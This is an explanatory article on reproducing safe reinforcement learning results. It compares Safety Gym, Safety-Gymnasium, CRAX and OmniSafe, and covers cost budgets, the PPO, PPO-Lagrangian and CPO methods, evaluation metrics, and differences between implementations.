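# Reproducible evaluation of safe reinforcement learning agents: benchmarks, time horizons and wrappers

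## Safe reinforcement learning and what it means to reproduce a result

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts in an environment. After each action, the environment returns a new observation and a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, which records harm or a broken rule. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost within a limit. Most of this training happens in simulators, where a crash injures nobody. Researchers compare their methods on published sets of simulated tasks, but these comparisons are of little use if nobody else can reproduce them.

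### A robot, some goals and some hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, describes Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks from the AI company OpenAI. The simplest task is enough to show all the parts of a safe reinforcement learning problem. A small robot drives around a flat arena, with one motor for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards. It earns reward for getting closer to a goal circle and more for entering it, and then the goal jumps to a new random place. Circular hazards are scattered over the floor. The robot can drive through them, but each step inside one has a cost of 1, while every other step has a cost of 0.

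Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, even if the robot reaches a goal sooner. The simulator then shuffles the layout and starts another episode. The policy is the rule that turns what the robot senses into a probability for each possible action. Here it is a neural network, which training changes. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode.

The cost matters because the shortest route to a goal often runs through a hazard. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) plot single episodes of two trained robots in *CRAX*, a newer suite with a similar task. The robot trained on reward alone cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The robot trained with a cost limit went around most of the hazards and still reached 31.

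### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward for each step and a rule for the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a budget. For a single cost, an episode length H and a budget d, the problem is

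$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Here π is the policy, r and c are the reward and cost at step t, and E is the average over all randomness in the layout, the physics and the policy's choices. If there are several costs, each has its own inequality. Ray and colleagues combine every kind of unsafe contact into one cost and set d = 25, so the robot may spend one step in forty inside a hazard.

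The limit applies to an average, so single episodes may exceed it. A robot that spends 50 steps in hazards in half its episodes, and none in the other half, has an expected cost of 25 and counts as safe. Anyone who worries more about the bad episodes needs a different constraint. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares several, including a limit on the average cost per step and a minimum probability that an episode's total cost stays within the budget.

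Ray and colleagues object to subtracting the cost from the reward because nobody can tell in advance which penalty weight will give the level of safety they want. If the weight is too small, the robot learns to drive through hazards, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A fixed weight also does nothing to keep the robot safe while it is still learning a good policy. Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, below which further reductions bring no useful gain, and a penalty has no equivalent to the budget d, which marks that point.

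### Which total, and safe when?

The formula above adds up costs at face value. Much of the theory uses a discounted total instead, in which a cost at step t counts only γ^t times its size, for some discount factor γ below 1. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, state the constraint that way, over an endless run of steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

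This greatly changes the meaning of d. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot's hazard steps fall evenly across the episode. At 25 hazard steps per 1,000, the undiscounted cost is 25 and the discounted cost is about 2.5, so a discounted budget of 25 would allow roughly 250 hazard steps. The discounted cost also depends on when the hazard steps occur. A stretch of 25 hazard steps has a discounted cost of about 22 if it begins at the start of the episode and about 0.15 if it begins at step 500.

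A cost limit such as "d = 25" is incomplete until the reader knows which sum it limits, and this can be easy to miss in a paper. Tomilin and colleagues define reward and cost with a discount, but they report undiscounted episode totals and call a policy safe when its undiscounted cost stays below 25.

An agent may have to be safe throughout training or only once training ends. OpenAI's announcement of its suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them, which requires safety throughout training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that many comparisons score only the return and cost of the final policy, and that the average cost over all of training is a separate measure. A robot can do badly on that measure and still end up with a safe policy. Even a run whose average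 cost matches the budget of 0.025 per step includes 250,000 steps inside hazards over the 10 million training steps that Ray and colleagues allow this robot.

Scoring agents on the end of training instead of the whole run can reverse their ranking, even when the task has no safety cost. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compared a new method, PPO, with an existing one, ACER, on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games and ACER 18 by average reward over all of training, but when the same runs were scored on their last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO 19.

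### How PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO treat the cost

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) leaves out the cost. It collects a batch of experience and raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. To keep one batch from wrecking the policy, it removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction (say, 20 per cent) from its old value. Researchers working on safe agents use PPO as a reference for roughly how much reward is available when harm does not count.

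PPO-Lagrangian keeps PPO's update and trains on the reward minus λ times the cost. The weight λ rises while the cost per episode exceeds the budget d and falls while the cost is below d, but it never drops below zero. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran experiments in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a rebuilt and enlarged version of Safety Gym, where PPO-Lagrangian's cost swung around the budget more visibly than CPO's.

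CPO, or constrained policy optimisation, works out the trade-off afresh at every update. Among policies close to the current one, it looks for the highest predicted reward with a predicted cost inside the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after one such update is at most

$$d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where δ is the permitted size of the update and ε is the most that one step under the new policy can change the expected long-run cost, over all states. At γ = 0.99 the factor γ/(1−γ)² is 9,900, so the guarantee leaves a lot of room, and the working algorithm adds further approximations.

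### Three things "reproduced" can mean

People use the word for claims of very different strength:

- Rerun: the same code, run again, gives the same numbers.
- Reimplementation: code that someone else wrote for the same method gives similar numbers.
- Transfer: the methods come out in the same order on another suite.

A rerun is the weakest of these, since it repeats any bug in the code. Even a rerun may not reproduce the result, because training uses random numbers for the network's starting weights, the layouts and the actions. A seed is the number that starts the random generator. With different seeds, the same code and settings can produce agents of quite different quality, so researchers repeat their runs.

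Reimplementation fails more often than researchers assume. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained five agents with each of five public implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, using matching settings and no safety constraint. Three implementations beat a professional human tester's score in half of their trials, and the other two did so in fewer than 15 per cent. The three stronger implementations still differed significantly from one another on nine games.

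One cause was a small difference in the limit on episode length. Two of the good implementations cut every episode off at 108,000 frames, while the third let episodes run longer because of an older library's default. On the game Atlantis, the third scored about 2.09 million, against 0.88 and 0.95 million for the others. With the same cap, it scored 0.85 million. This fix resolved three of the nine discrepancies. Hundal and colleagues also tried removing two other inconsistencies, in how the programs clip and average gradients, but neither change made a difference, and the discrepancies in the other six games remain unexplained.

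Safe agents show the same problem, and the verdict on their safety can change too. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO, their own library of methods, with older code for the same methods, at a cost budget of 25. On their version of the robot-and-hazards task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost ended at 1.50 times the budget in SafePO and 0.77 times the budget in OpenAI's older code, so the agent was unsafe in one library and safe in the other. The SafePO agent did not gain reward in exchange for its higher cost, as it earned 47 per cent of plain PPO's reward, against 66 per cent for the older code. Ji and colleagues offer the comparison as evidence that SafePO is correct, and over ten tasks together it holds up well against the older code. But each entry rests on few seeds and ten evaluation iterations, so some of the gap on a single task may be due to chance.

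The best-known test of whether a result transfers to new tasks involves CPO. In 2017, Achiam and colleagues reported that CPO successfully enforced constraints on simulated walking robots. Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, later found that it failed to satisfy the constraints on virtually every Safety Gym task, while the Lagrangian methods more or less satisfied them. They say this contradicts the earlier result and infer that the new tasks are harder. That may well be right, but they also left out a learned failure predictor used in the 2017 experiments, so the tasks were not the only thing that changed.

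A ranking can also change when the task stays the same. Hundal and colleagues used a different implementation to repeat a study of which settings suit DDPG, another training method, on a simulated running robot. Two of the study's three conclusions no longer held. In one case, a network that had clearly beaten two smaller ones now only matched one of them.

### What has to be fixed

The same nine items matter for all three claims, but what it takes to fix them differs.

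| Item | Rerun | Reimplementation | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment version | Identical | Identical | Different by design; name both |
| Physics engine | Identical release | Identical release | May differ; name both |
| Episode length | Identical | Identical, set by hand and not left to a default | State both, since d depends on it |
| Cost definition | Identical | Identical, checked in the code | Same kind of harm on the same scale, or an explicit conversion |
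| Budget | Identical | Identical, with the type of total stated | Equally strict, which may need a different number |
| Training steps | Identical | Identical | Enough for every method on both suites |
| Seeds | The same values | The same number of seeds | Enough on both suites to separate the methods |
| Tuning effort | None; copy the settings | Copy the settings and report any change | The same search for every method |
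| Evaluation episodes | The same number and seeds | The same number | The same number for every method |

Using the same cost budget as another paper is not enough to make the results comparable. Ray and colleagues, in Safety Gym, and Tomilin and colleagues, in CRAX, both set the budget to d = 25. In Safety Gym, each step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1, however deep the robot is, while in CRAX the cost of some hazards grows as the robot goes further in. The same budget therefore permits different amounts of driving through hazards. Ray and colleagues also used three seeds and 10 million steps for the simpler robots, while Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds and 500 million steps, and evaluated each final policy over 128 episodes.

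Tuning effort is the hardest item for a paper to specify, and it can decide a ranking alone. Ray and colleagues tuned their methods by hand and warn against reading the results as the best each can do. On a task where the robot pushes a block to a goal, for example, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping fraction, which has nothing to do with safety, from 0.3 to 0.1. The reward of PPO-Lagrangian and two related methods rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had been beating them.

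### Two numbers that move together

Results in safe reinforcement learning have two scores per task, return and cost, rather than the single score used in ordinary reinforcement learning. A method can improve one by making the other worse, and the trade-off can be large. Ji and colleagues report that on tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 per cent lower cost than PPO but also 45 per cent lower reward.

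This makes a failed reproduction hard to interpret. In the same authors' comparison of libraries, three implementations of CPO trained a wheeled robot to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and all three exceeded the cost budget. One earned 46 per cent of PPO's reward at 1.25 times the budget, another 78 per cent at 1.63 times, and the last 94 per cent at 2.49 times. The last earned about twice the reward of the first but also incurred about twice the cost, so their ranking depends on which measure is used. All three may have learned about equally well and settled at different points on the same trade-off, but three pairs of numbers are not enough to tell.

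At the other extreme, an agent can meet the budget by achieving nothing. On Safety Gym's tasks for a four-legged robot, Ray and colleagues measured almost no excess cost for PPO-Lagrangian but an average return of 0.0, on a scale where PPO scores 1.

The budget d also makes the scoring discontinuous. Ray and colleagues rank every agent that exceeds it below every agent that stays within it, which is reasonable if the limit is meant to be binding. But where hazards lie on the short route, the best permitted policy will tend to use most of its budget, so good methods end up with costs close to d. With a budget of 25, two runs with equal return and costs of 24 and 26 are nearly the same result, but the first passes and the second fails. Changing d only moves this threshold, and it changes both return and cost. Gu and colleagues warn that too loose a cost specification may fail to keep the agent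 safe, while a bound of zero may ruin the reward. A reproduction therefore has to match both return and cost at the same budget, with enough runs to tell whether the method meets that budget.

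## Safety Gym: the first shared tasks and scoring protocol

OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019, when researchers on safe agents had no standard tasks. Ray and colleagues complained that each paper used its own environments and evaluation, which made it hard to tell which methods deserved more work. The nearest forerunner was *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues. It was a set of small grid tasks for several safety problems, but only one of the tasks measured safe exploration.

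Scoring varied as much as the tasks did. Some papers, including the one that introduced CPO, plotted cost over training and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the budget. Others counted how often the agent entered an undesired state during training. Ray and colleagues preferred counting because it covers everything the agent did. They also thought popular benchmarks such as Atari games required little or no generalisation.

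### Twenty-seven environments

The suite combines three robots, three tasks and three levels. Point is the small robot from the previous section. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk before it can do any of the tasks. In Goal the robot drives to a series of target circles, in Button it presses whichever button is lit, and in Push it moves a box to a target. An environment's name gives the robot, task and level, as in PointGoal1.

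The levels set how much there is to avoid. Besides hazards, the arena can contain fragile vases, rigid pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called "gremlins". Level 0 has none of these, and its nine environments are for debugging. An agent that cannot reach goals in PointGoal0 is failing for some reason other than how it handles cost. The other 18 environments, at levels 1 and 2, are the benchmark itself. The range of difficulty lets researchers try ideas quickly on easy tasks before moving to hard ones.

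Moving up a level can also change what counts as harm. PointGoal1 contains one vase, which the robot can hit without penalty, while in PointGoal2 the robot has to avoid vases and more hazards. A drop in score between the two levels therefore combines the effects of a more crowded arena and a stricter rule.

Because the layout changes with every episode, an agent cannot succeed by memorising one route. Ray and colleagues did not set aside separate layouts for testing, although their tools allow it. The scores therefore measure how well an agent handles new layouts of the kind it trained on, but not how well it would handle other kinds.

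At each step, the environment returns the reward, a cost for each kind of unsafe contact and one combined cost, through a programming interface that was replaced in a later rebuild. It does not return a budget, because Ray and colleagues leave both the budget and the type of constraint to the user. Their d = 25 is a setting of their experiments. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) used 25 on PointGoal1, 50 on CarButton1 and 200 on DoggoButton1. Results reported on the same Safety Gym environment can therefore be for different problems.

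### Three measurements and a ranking rule

Ray and colleagues ran their own baselines with the settings given earlier: 1,000-step episodes, a budget of 25, three seeds and, for Point and Car, 10 million training steps. Doggo trained for ten times as long. For each run they took three measurements:

1. Final return: the average total reward per episode at the end of training.
2. Final cost: the average total cost per episode at the end of training, which they compare with d.
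3. Cost rate: all the cost from the whole of training, divided by the number of steps.

Agents over budget rank last. Between two agents that meet the budget after equally long training, one beats the other if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither wins. Once an agent meets the budget, its final cost no longer affects the comparison, so ending at 5 rather than 24 gives it no advantage.

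### Cost rate

In symbols, with N for the number of training steps, the cost rate is

$$\rho_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}c_t .$$

The average cost of a training episode is ρ times the episode length of 1,000 steps, so the average episode met the budget if that cost was at most 25.

Ray and colleagues call the choice of cost rate as a measure "potentially controversial". Their main argument is that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events per step of training. Total cost would capture the same thing, but it grows with the length of the run, so it cannot be used to compare runs of different lengths. They also rejected adding up only the cost above the budget, because equal amounts of cost usually carry equal risk, whether above or below the budget.

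They also admit two weaknesses of averaging over the whole run: the average can hide a period of very unsafe training, and training for longer can lower it. Suppose a Point robot averages 100 unsafe steps per episode for its first million training steps and 10 per episode for the next nine million. Its average over the whole run is 19, within the budget of 25, even though it spent a tenth of its training at four times that budget. Another ten million steps at the lower level would reduce the average to 14.5 without undoing any of the early harm.

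The cost rate's other weakness is that it can hide unstable training. One run might produce policies with a steady expected cost of 20, while another alternates between 0 and 40. Both have a cost rate of 0.02. Theorists have met the same problem. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (2024) describes how episodes under budget cancel out violations when researchers sum expected cost minus budget over all episodes, and contrasts this with a stricter count that includes only the positive differences. With a budget of 25, the steady run scores zero on the stricter count, while the alternating run adds 15 each time its policy has an expected cost of 40.

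The cost rate is the better measure if every unsafe step does the same damage, because the two runs then did equal harm and should score the same. But if no policy should exceed the budget of 25 even temporarily, the stricter count is better, since only it shows the violation.

### Turning three measurements into comparable scores

Raw returns differ a great deal between tasks, so Ray and colleagues divide by the results of plain PPO, which ignores cost. Write J_r, J_c and ρ_c for a run's return, cost and cost rate, and add the superscript PPO for the baseline's values in the same environment. The normalised scores are

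$$\bar J_r=\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\mathrm{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}-d)},\qquad \bar\rho_c=\frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^{\mathrm{PPO}}},$$

with ε set to one millionth to prevent division by zero. To reduce noise, they averaged PPO's return and cost over its last five rounds of training.

In an invented example, PPO finishes with a return of 20, a cost of 75 and a cost rate of 0.08, while a constrained agent finishes with 12, 35 and 0.04. The constrained agent's normalised return is 12/20 = 0.6 and its normalised cost rate is 0.04/0.08 = 0.5. Its normalised violation is (35 − 25)/(75 − 25) = 0.2, so it exceeds the cost limit of 25 by a fifth as much as PPO does.

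The same excess over budget gives a lower violation score when PPO's cost is higher. If PPO's cost had been 225, the ten unsafe steps over budget would have scored 0.05. If PPO stayed within the budget, the denominator would shrink to one millionth and a single step over would score a million. Runs below the budget score zero rather than a negative number, so a method whose runs scatter evenly around 25 still averages a little above zero. Ray and colleagues accept an average violation "within noise of zero", but they do not say how much counts as noise, which is hard to judge with three seeds.

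All three scores also depend on which PPO implementation produced the baseline. Recomputing them with another implementation may give different numbers for the same agent. This is a real risk because Hundal and colleagues found large differences between public PPO implementations.

### The baseline results

The baselines included TRPO, an older relative of PPO that puts an explicit limit on how far each update may move the policy. CPO is TRPO with a cost constraint built into the update, and TRPO-Lagrangian is TRPO with an adjustable penalty. Ray and colleagues report these averages over all 18 environments:

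| Method | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods removed about 97 and 98 per cent of PPO's excess cost, but lost between two thirds and three quarters of its return. CPO kept more than twice as much return as either, but also 59 per cent of the excess cost. It ranks below them because the ranking rule considers the cost limit before return. Someone with no fixed limit in mind could reasonably see CPO as a different compromise between return and cost.

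The averages combine very different results. On the Point robot, CPO matched PPO's return (1.005) with about a third of PPO's excess cost. On Doggo, CPO exceeded the budget by slightly more than PPO did (1.065), even though PPO does not account for the budget. TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 0.565 on Point to 0.054 on Doggo, and from 0.509 at level 1 to 0.153 at level 2. Plain PPO learned to make Doggo walk, and the Lagrangian methods could steer Point past hazards, but no method made Doggo walk while avoiding hazards.

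Achiam, who also led the work on CPO, later attributed its failure in the Safety Gym runs to errors in predicting cost. The cost that CPO predicted for each new policy appeared to stay within the limit while the true cost did not.

Achiam also found that the Lagrangian methods made the cost oscillate around its limit. Their penalty weight grows for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit, and it keeps pushing the cost lower. The weight then shrinks until the cost rises past the limit again. On DoggoButton1 this cycle lasted throughout training. A run can therefore get a good final violation score after exceeding the limit many times. Achiam damped the cycle by making the weight also depend on the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing.

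Not all later measurements repeat the 2019 order. The documentation of OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, includes a *Case Study* in which CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both earn high rewards, but PPO-Lagrangian's violations fluctuate more. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested both on the rebuilt version of PointGoal1 with the same cost budget of 25. This time CPO met the budget, with an average cost of 19 and a return of 2.9, while PPO-Lagrangian missed it, with a cost of 55 and a return of 10.2. They trained for one million steps, a tenth of the 2019 allowance, with three runs of CPO and four of PPO-Lagrangian. The test is too different to overturn the earlier result, but it is a good reason to quote "Lagrangian methods beat CPO" only with the code, training length and environment version.

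### The case for keeping reward and cost apart

Safety Gym has two signals because OpenAI wanted constrained reinforcement learning to become the standard way of stating safety requirements. OpenAI illustrated its objection to fixed penalties with a self-driving car that pays a fine for each collision. It argued that the designer should choose an acceptable collision rate and let training determine the fine.

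Ray and colleagues add that engineers in other fields already work this way, identifying hazards and then restricting the system's behaviour to avoid them. They also conjecture that a separate cost could be reused across tasks. A reward for assembling widgets is of little use for assembling anything else, but a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They suggest testing the conjecture by giving a trained agent a new task under the old safety rules, but they do not do so in their own experiments.

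Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it leaves out a kind of harm, the agent can cause that harm and stay within the cost limit, so the problem of specifying what people want has only moved from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues answer that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. That is a fair answer, but a learned cost can have gaps too. Safety Gym cannot settle the dispute because its designers decided in advance what counts as unsafe. Achiam himself calls its hazards "crude representations" of those in robotics, and considers the suite useful for judging a learning method but not whether a real system is safe to deploy.

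### What a budget on the average lets through

Choosing an acceptable collision rate means accepting some collisions. The average can also hide how bad single episodes get. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within the budget, but each of those ten episodes reaches four times the budget.

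Tetteh and Fleming measured the problem by averaging the cost of the worst tenth of episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). They ran five standard methods on three navigation tasks from the rebuilt suite, though not every method on every task. CVaR ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget.

Most of the policies behind those figures had mean costs of 47 or more, so they would have failed on mean cost alone. The few policies that passed on mean cost are better evidence that averages can hide danger. CPO on PointGoal1 had a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On PointPush1, Tetteh and Fleming's own method had a mean of 20 and a worst-tenth average of 204. Costs are never negative, so the worst tenth can average at most ten times the overall mean. Tetteh and Fleming's policy is at that maximum, after rounding, so nearly all its unsafe steps fell in a tenth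 of its episodes.

The same arithmetic supports one defence of expected-cost budgets, which is that tightening them also limits the cost of the worst episodes. If a policy's mean cost is 2.5, the worst tenth of its episodes cannot average more than 25. However, a budget that tight may prevent the agent from doing its task. On simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit, Tetteh and Fleming found that stricter budgets produced Lagrangian policies whose worst episodes were safe, but they tried this with only one seed.

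A second defence is to keep the separate cost and change the constraint. Ray and colleagues point out that the CMDP framework extends to several alternatives. One is the probability limit that Gu and colleagues describe, also called a chance constraint. For a cost level C it reads

$$P\Big(\sum_t c_t\ge C\Big)\le p.$$

With C = 25 and p = 0.05, the policy with ten bad episodes in a hundred fails, since 10 per cent of its episodes reach 25. A limit of 25 on CVaR rejects it too, because its worst tenth averages 100. The strictest of the alternatives applies to every state s separately,

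$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[c(s,a)\big]\le d\quad\text{for all } s,$$

so that safe behaviour in one place cannot pay for danger in another. Here d limits the expected cost of a single action, and 25 would be meaningless when no action can cost more than 1.

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger or tail-aware constraints on PointGoal1. One of them gives the agent its remaining budget as information and replaces its reward with a penalty once it has exceeded that budget. None of the 17 policies they plot, including an unconstrained reference, reduced the cost of its worst tenth of episodes to 25. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero while that cost stayed above about 130. Safe episodes that also earn a good return seem to be too rare on such tasks. On PointButton1, they made up 7 per cent of the episodes of the one policy examined.

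This is weak evidence that no method could do it. Each constraint setting had a single training run, and the worst episodes came under control only in locomotion tasks, so the type of task may matter more than how the costs are spread. The results do show that the choice of constraint can change how a policy is judged, which readers can't check when a benchmark publishes only average costs. Ray and colleagues' tables contain only averages, so readers can't work out how bad the worst episodes of the 2019 baselines were.

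## Safety-Gymnasium: what changed when the suite was rebuilt

Safety Gym simulates its robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies and the contacts between them. Its Python code reached MuJoCo through a separate library, mujoco-py, which its developers stopped maintaining after 2021. mujoco-py rendered images slowly on servers without a display, and it needed particular versions of the GCC compiler. Relying on this library made Safety Gym awkward to install, which made results on its tasks harder to reproduce.

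Ji and colleagues at Peking University released Safety-Gymnasium in 2023 as a replacement. It calls MuJoCo directly, installs with one command and, by their account, renders twice as fast on an ordinary processor. It also uses the programming interface of Gymnasium, the maintained successor to OpenAI's Gym.

### New robots, tasks and costs

The rebuilt suite keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots and adds two more, Racecar and the four-legged Ant. It also keeps the Goal, Button and Push tasks and adds three new ones. In Circle, the robot gets the most reward by driving around a circle, but part of the circle lies beyond walls, and crossing them incurs a cost. In Run, the robot has to reach the far side of the map. In Velocity, standard simulated walkers and runners get more reward the faster they move, but incur a cost for exceeding a speed limit.

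In the multi-agent tasks, several agents each control some of the joints of one robot. They share a reward, but each has its own costs and budgets. The suite also has camera-based tasks and a set in which two robot hands throw and catch a ball. In one version of the hand task, a finger joint that can move 20 degrees either way incurs a cost of 1 whenever it bends more than 10.

Published descriptions disagree about how the Velocity tasks, which set a speed limit, define cost. Ji and colleagues write that the cost is the size of the robot's velocity. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation*, describe a cost of 1 for each step above a set speed. The published scores fit the second description, because plain PPO's cost comes close to 1,000, the number of steps in an episode, but never exceeds it. Anyone who rebuilt these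 tasks from the first description would get a different problem, and a budget of 25 would mean something different.

### The same name with different scores

PointGoal1 exists in both suites, but it is not quite the same task. Ji and colleagues found that the Point and Car robots oscillated too much as they drove, and adjusted the parameters of both models to reduce this. This sensible fix probably affects both the reward and cost scores. A steadier robot can pass closer to a hazard without slipping into it, so the same driving strategy may earn more reward at a lower cost. The change of physics software could also shift the scores.

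It is hard to say how much the rebuild itself changed agents' results, because researchers who moved to the new suite often changed their training code at the same time. In Ray and colleagues' 2019 results, CPO matched PPO's return on the Point robot, averaged over its tasks. On the rebuilt PointButton1, CPO earned only 12 per cent of PPO's return in SafePO, Ji and colleagues' own library. In the same comparison, OpenAI's older CPO code earned 70 per cent, though its safety cost was 3.0 times the budget, compared with 1.6 times for SafePO. The choice of code therefore accounts for a large part of the gap. A third implementation, RL-Safety-Algorithms, did worse than both, earning 3 per cent of PPO's return at 3.25 times the budget.

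By convention, the name of a Gym-style environment ends in a version number, such as the v0 in SafetyPointGoal1-v0. Maintainers are meant to raise this number when they change the task in a way that could affect scores. If they changed the reward and released a v1, readers could tell from the names that a paper using v0 and a paper using v1 had tested different tasks.

Version numbers only track changes within one suite, and only those that the maintainers notice and consider important. The rebuilt PointGoal1 is numbered version 0, so the number doesn't show that its robot differs from the one in 2019. Version numbers also don't cover anything outside the environment, such as the installed release of MuJoCo, the length of training or the cost budget. Gu, Shi and colleagues set a budget of 0.5 on SafetyAntVelocity-v1, while the OmniSafe developers used 25 on an environment with the same name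 and version. In OmniSafe's results, PPO-Lagrangian has an average cost of 12 on that task, which is well within the budget of 25 but 24 times the budget of 0.5.

### Sixteen algorithms, 54 environments

Ji and colleagues describe their evaluation as 16 algorithms on 54 environments. The environments comprise 40 for navigation (five robots, each on four tasks at two levels), six for Velocity and eight for multi-agent Velocity. No algorithm ran on all 54, since 12 control a single agent and four control several. The results tables cover 13 of the 16 algorithms and leave out three that do not account for cost.

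The cost budget was 25 throughout. Each score averages ten evaluation iterations over "multiple random seeds". The paper gives a seed count only in its comparison of libraries, where "over 3 seeds" could mean exactly three or more than three. The tables give averages without standard deviations, so a reader can't tell whether an average cost of 24 means that every seed came close to 24 or that the runs varied widely.

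The Velocity tasks were easier. Plain PPO's cost ranged from 171 to 960 per episode, while the eight constrained methods stayed within the cost limit in 44 of 48 method-task pairs. Ji and colleagues say that all eight had average costs within the limit, which is true when costs are averaged over the six tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian only just met it, averaging 24.4 despite a cost of 59.9 on the humanoid robot.

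Navigation was harder. On the 20 tasks at level 1, PPO-Lagrangian finished over budget on 6 and CPO on 12. But PPO-Lagrangian often stayed within budget by doing very little. On DoggoGoal1 it had zero cost and a return of 2.0, against PPO's 43.1. At level 2 of the same task, none of the eight constrained methods had a return above 0.3, while PPO's was 42.0. Ray and colleagues saw the same symptoms with Doggo in 2019, so the rebuild did not fix the problem.

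One method in the comparison, CPPO-PID, damps the swings in the penalty weight much as Achiam proposed. Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of its training in the most unsafe range than PPO-Lagrangian did, at a similar reward. Yet it finished over budget on 11 of the 20 level-1 tasks, nearly twice as many as PPO-Lagrangian, so steadier training does not guarantee that an agent finishes within budget.

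Some of the navigation scores look odd. An agent that ignores cost should be able to get at least as high a return as one that has to limit it, but on PointCircle1 PPO had a return of 55 while CPO had 92. Among the other constrained methods, PPO-Lagrangian and two newer methods, CUP and FOCOPS, had returns between 45 and 47, while the rest had returns between 73 and 94. The methods split into the same two groups on PointCircle2 and on both Car versions of the task, but not on the Ant versions. Some methods may learn to circle much faster than others, but running the two groups on slightly different versions of Circle would also produce this pattern. The tables don't include enough information to tell which explanation is right.

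Ji and colleagues also compare SafePO with other libraries using a single number, average reward divided by average cost over ten tasks. For CPO, SafePO scores 0.56, OpenAI's older code 0.27 and RL-Safety-Algorithms 0.17. This ratio goes up when an agent reduces a cost that was already within the budget, which Ray and colleagues' ranking rule deliberately ignores. It can also hide which tasks produced the difference. For FOCOPS, SafePO scores 0.52 and the original code 0.39, because the original code's cost on the four navigation tasks was between 1.5 and 6 times the budget. On the six Velocity tasks, the original code always met the budget and got more reward than SafePO on four of them, so someone working on speed limits would have good reason to prefer it.

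### What OmniSafe publishes

Ji also led the work on OmniSafe, a larger library from the same group. Its benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, gives readers more of what they need for a rerun than most papers do. It provides each algorithm's default settings, scripts, training curves, raw data and detailed logs. It reports results with standard deviations for 20 algorithms on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each after 10 million training steps with a budget of 25. The sample script lists its five seeds (0, 5, 10, 15 and 20). The developers recommend running on ordinary processors rather than graphics cards because they produced their own results that way.

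Readers must still fill some gaps. The sample script lists tasks under names such as "SafetyHopper", whereas the results are for "SafetyHopperVelocity-v1", so the script doesn't identify the task version. The script's alternative setting for runs of about one million steps keeps the same 500 rounds of training but cuts each round from 20,000 steps to 2,048. With episodes of 1,000 steps, the algorithm then estimates its cost from about two episodes per round instead of 20. The short run therefore differs from the first tenth of the long one, and the difference will probably affect Lagrangian methods, because their penalty weight depends on the cost estimate.

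OmniSafe also compares its code with two general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On SafetyHalfCheetahVelocity-v1, where a two-legged robot runs forwards, PPO had these returns:

| Implementation of PPO | Return (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| OmniSafe | 3,507 ± 1,564 |
| Tianshou | 6,299 ± 1,692 |
| Stable-Baselines3 | 5,075 ± 2,225 |

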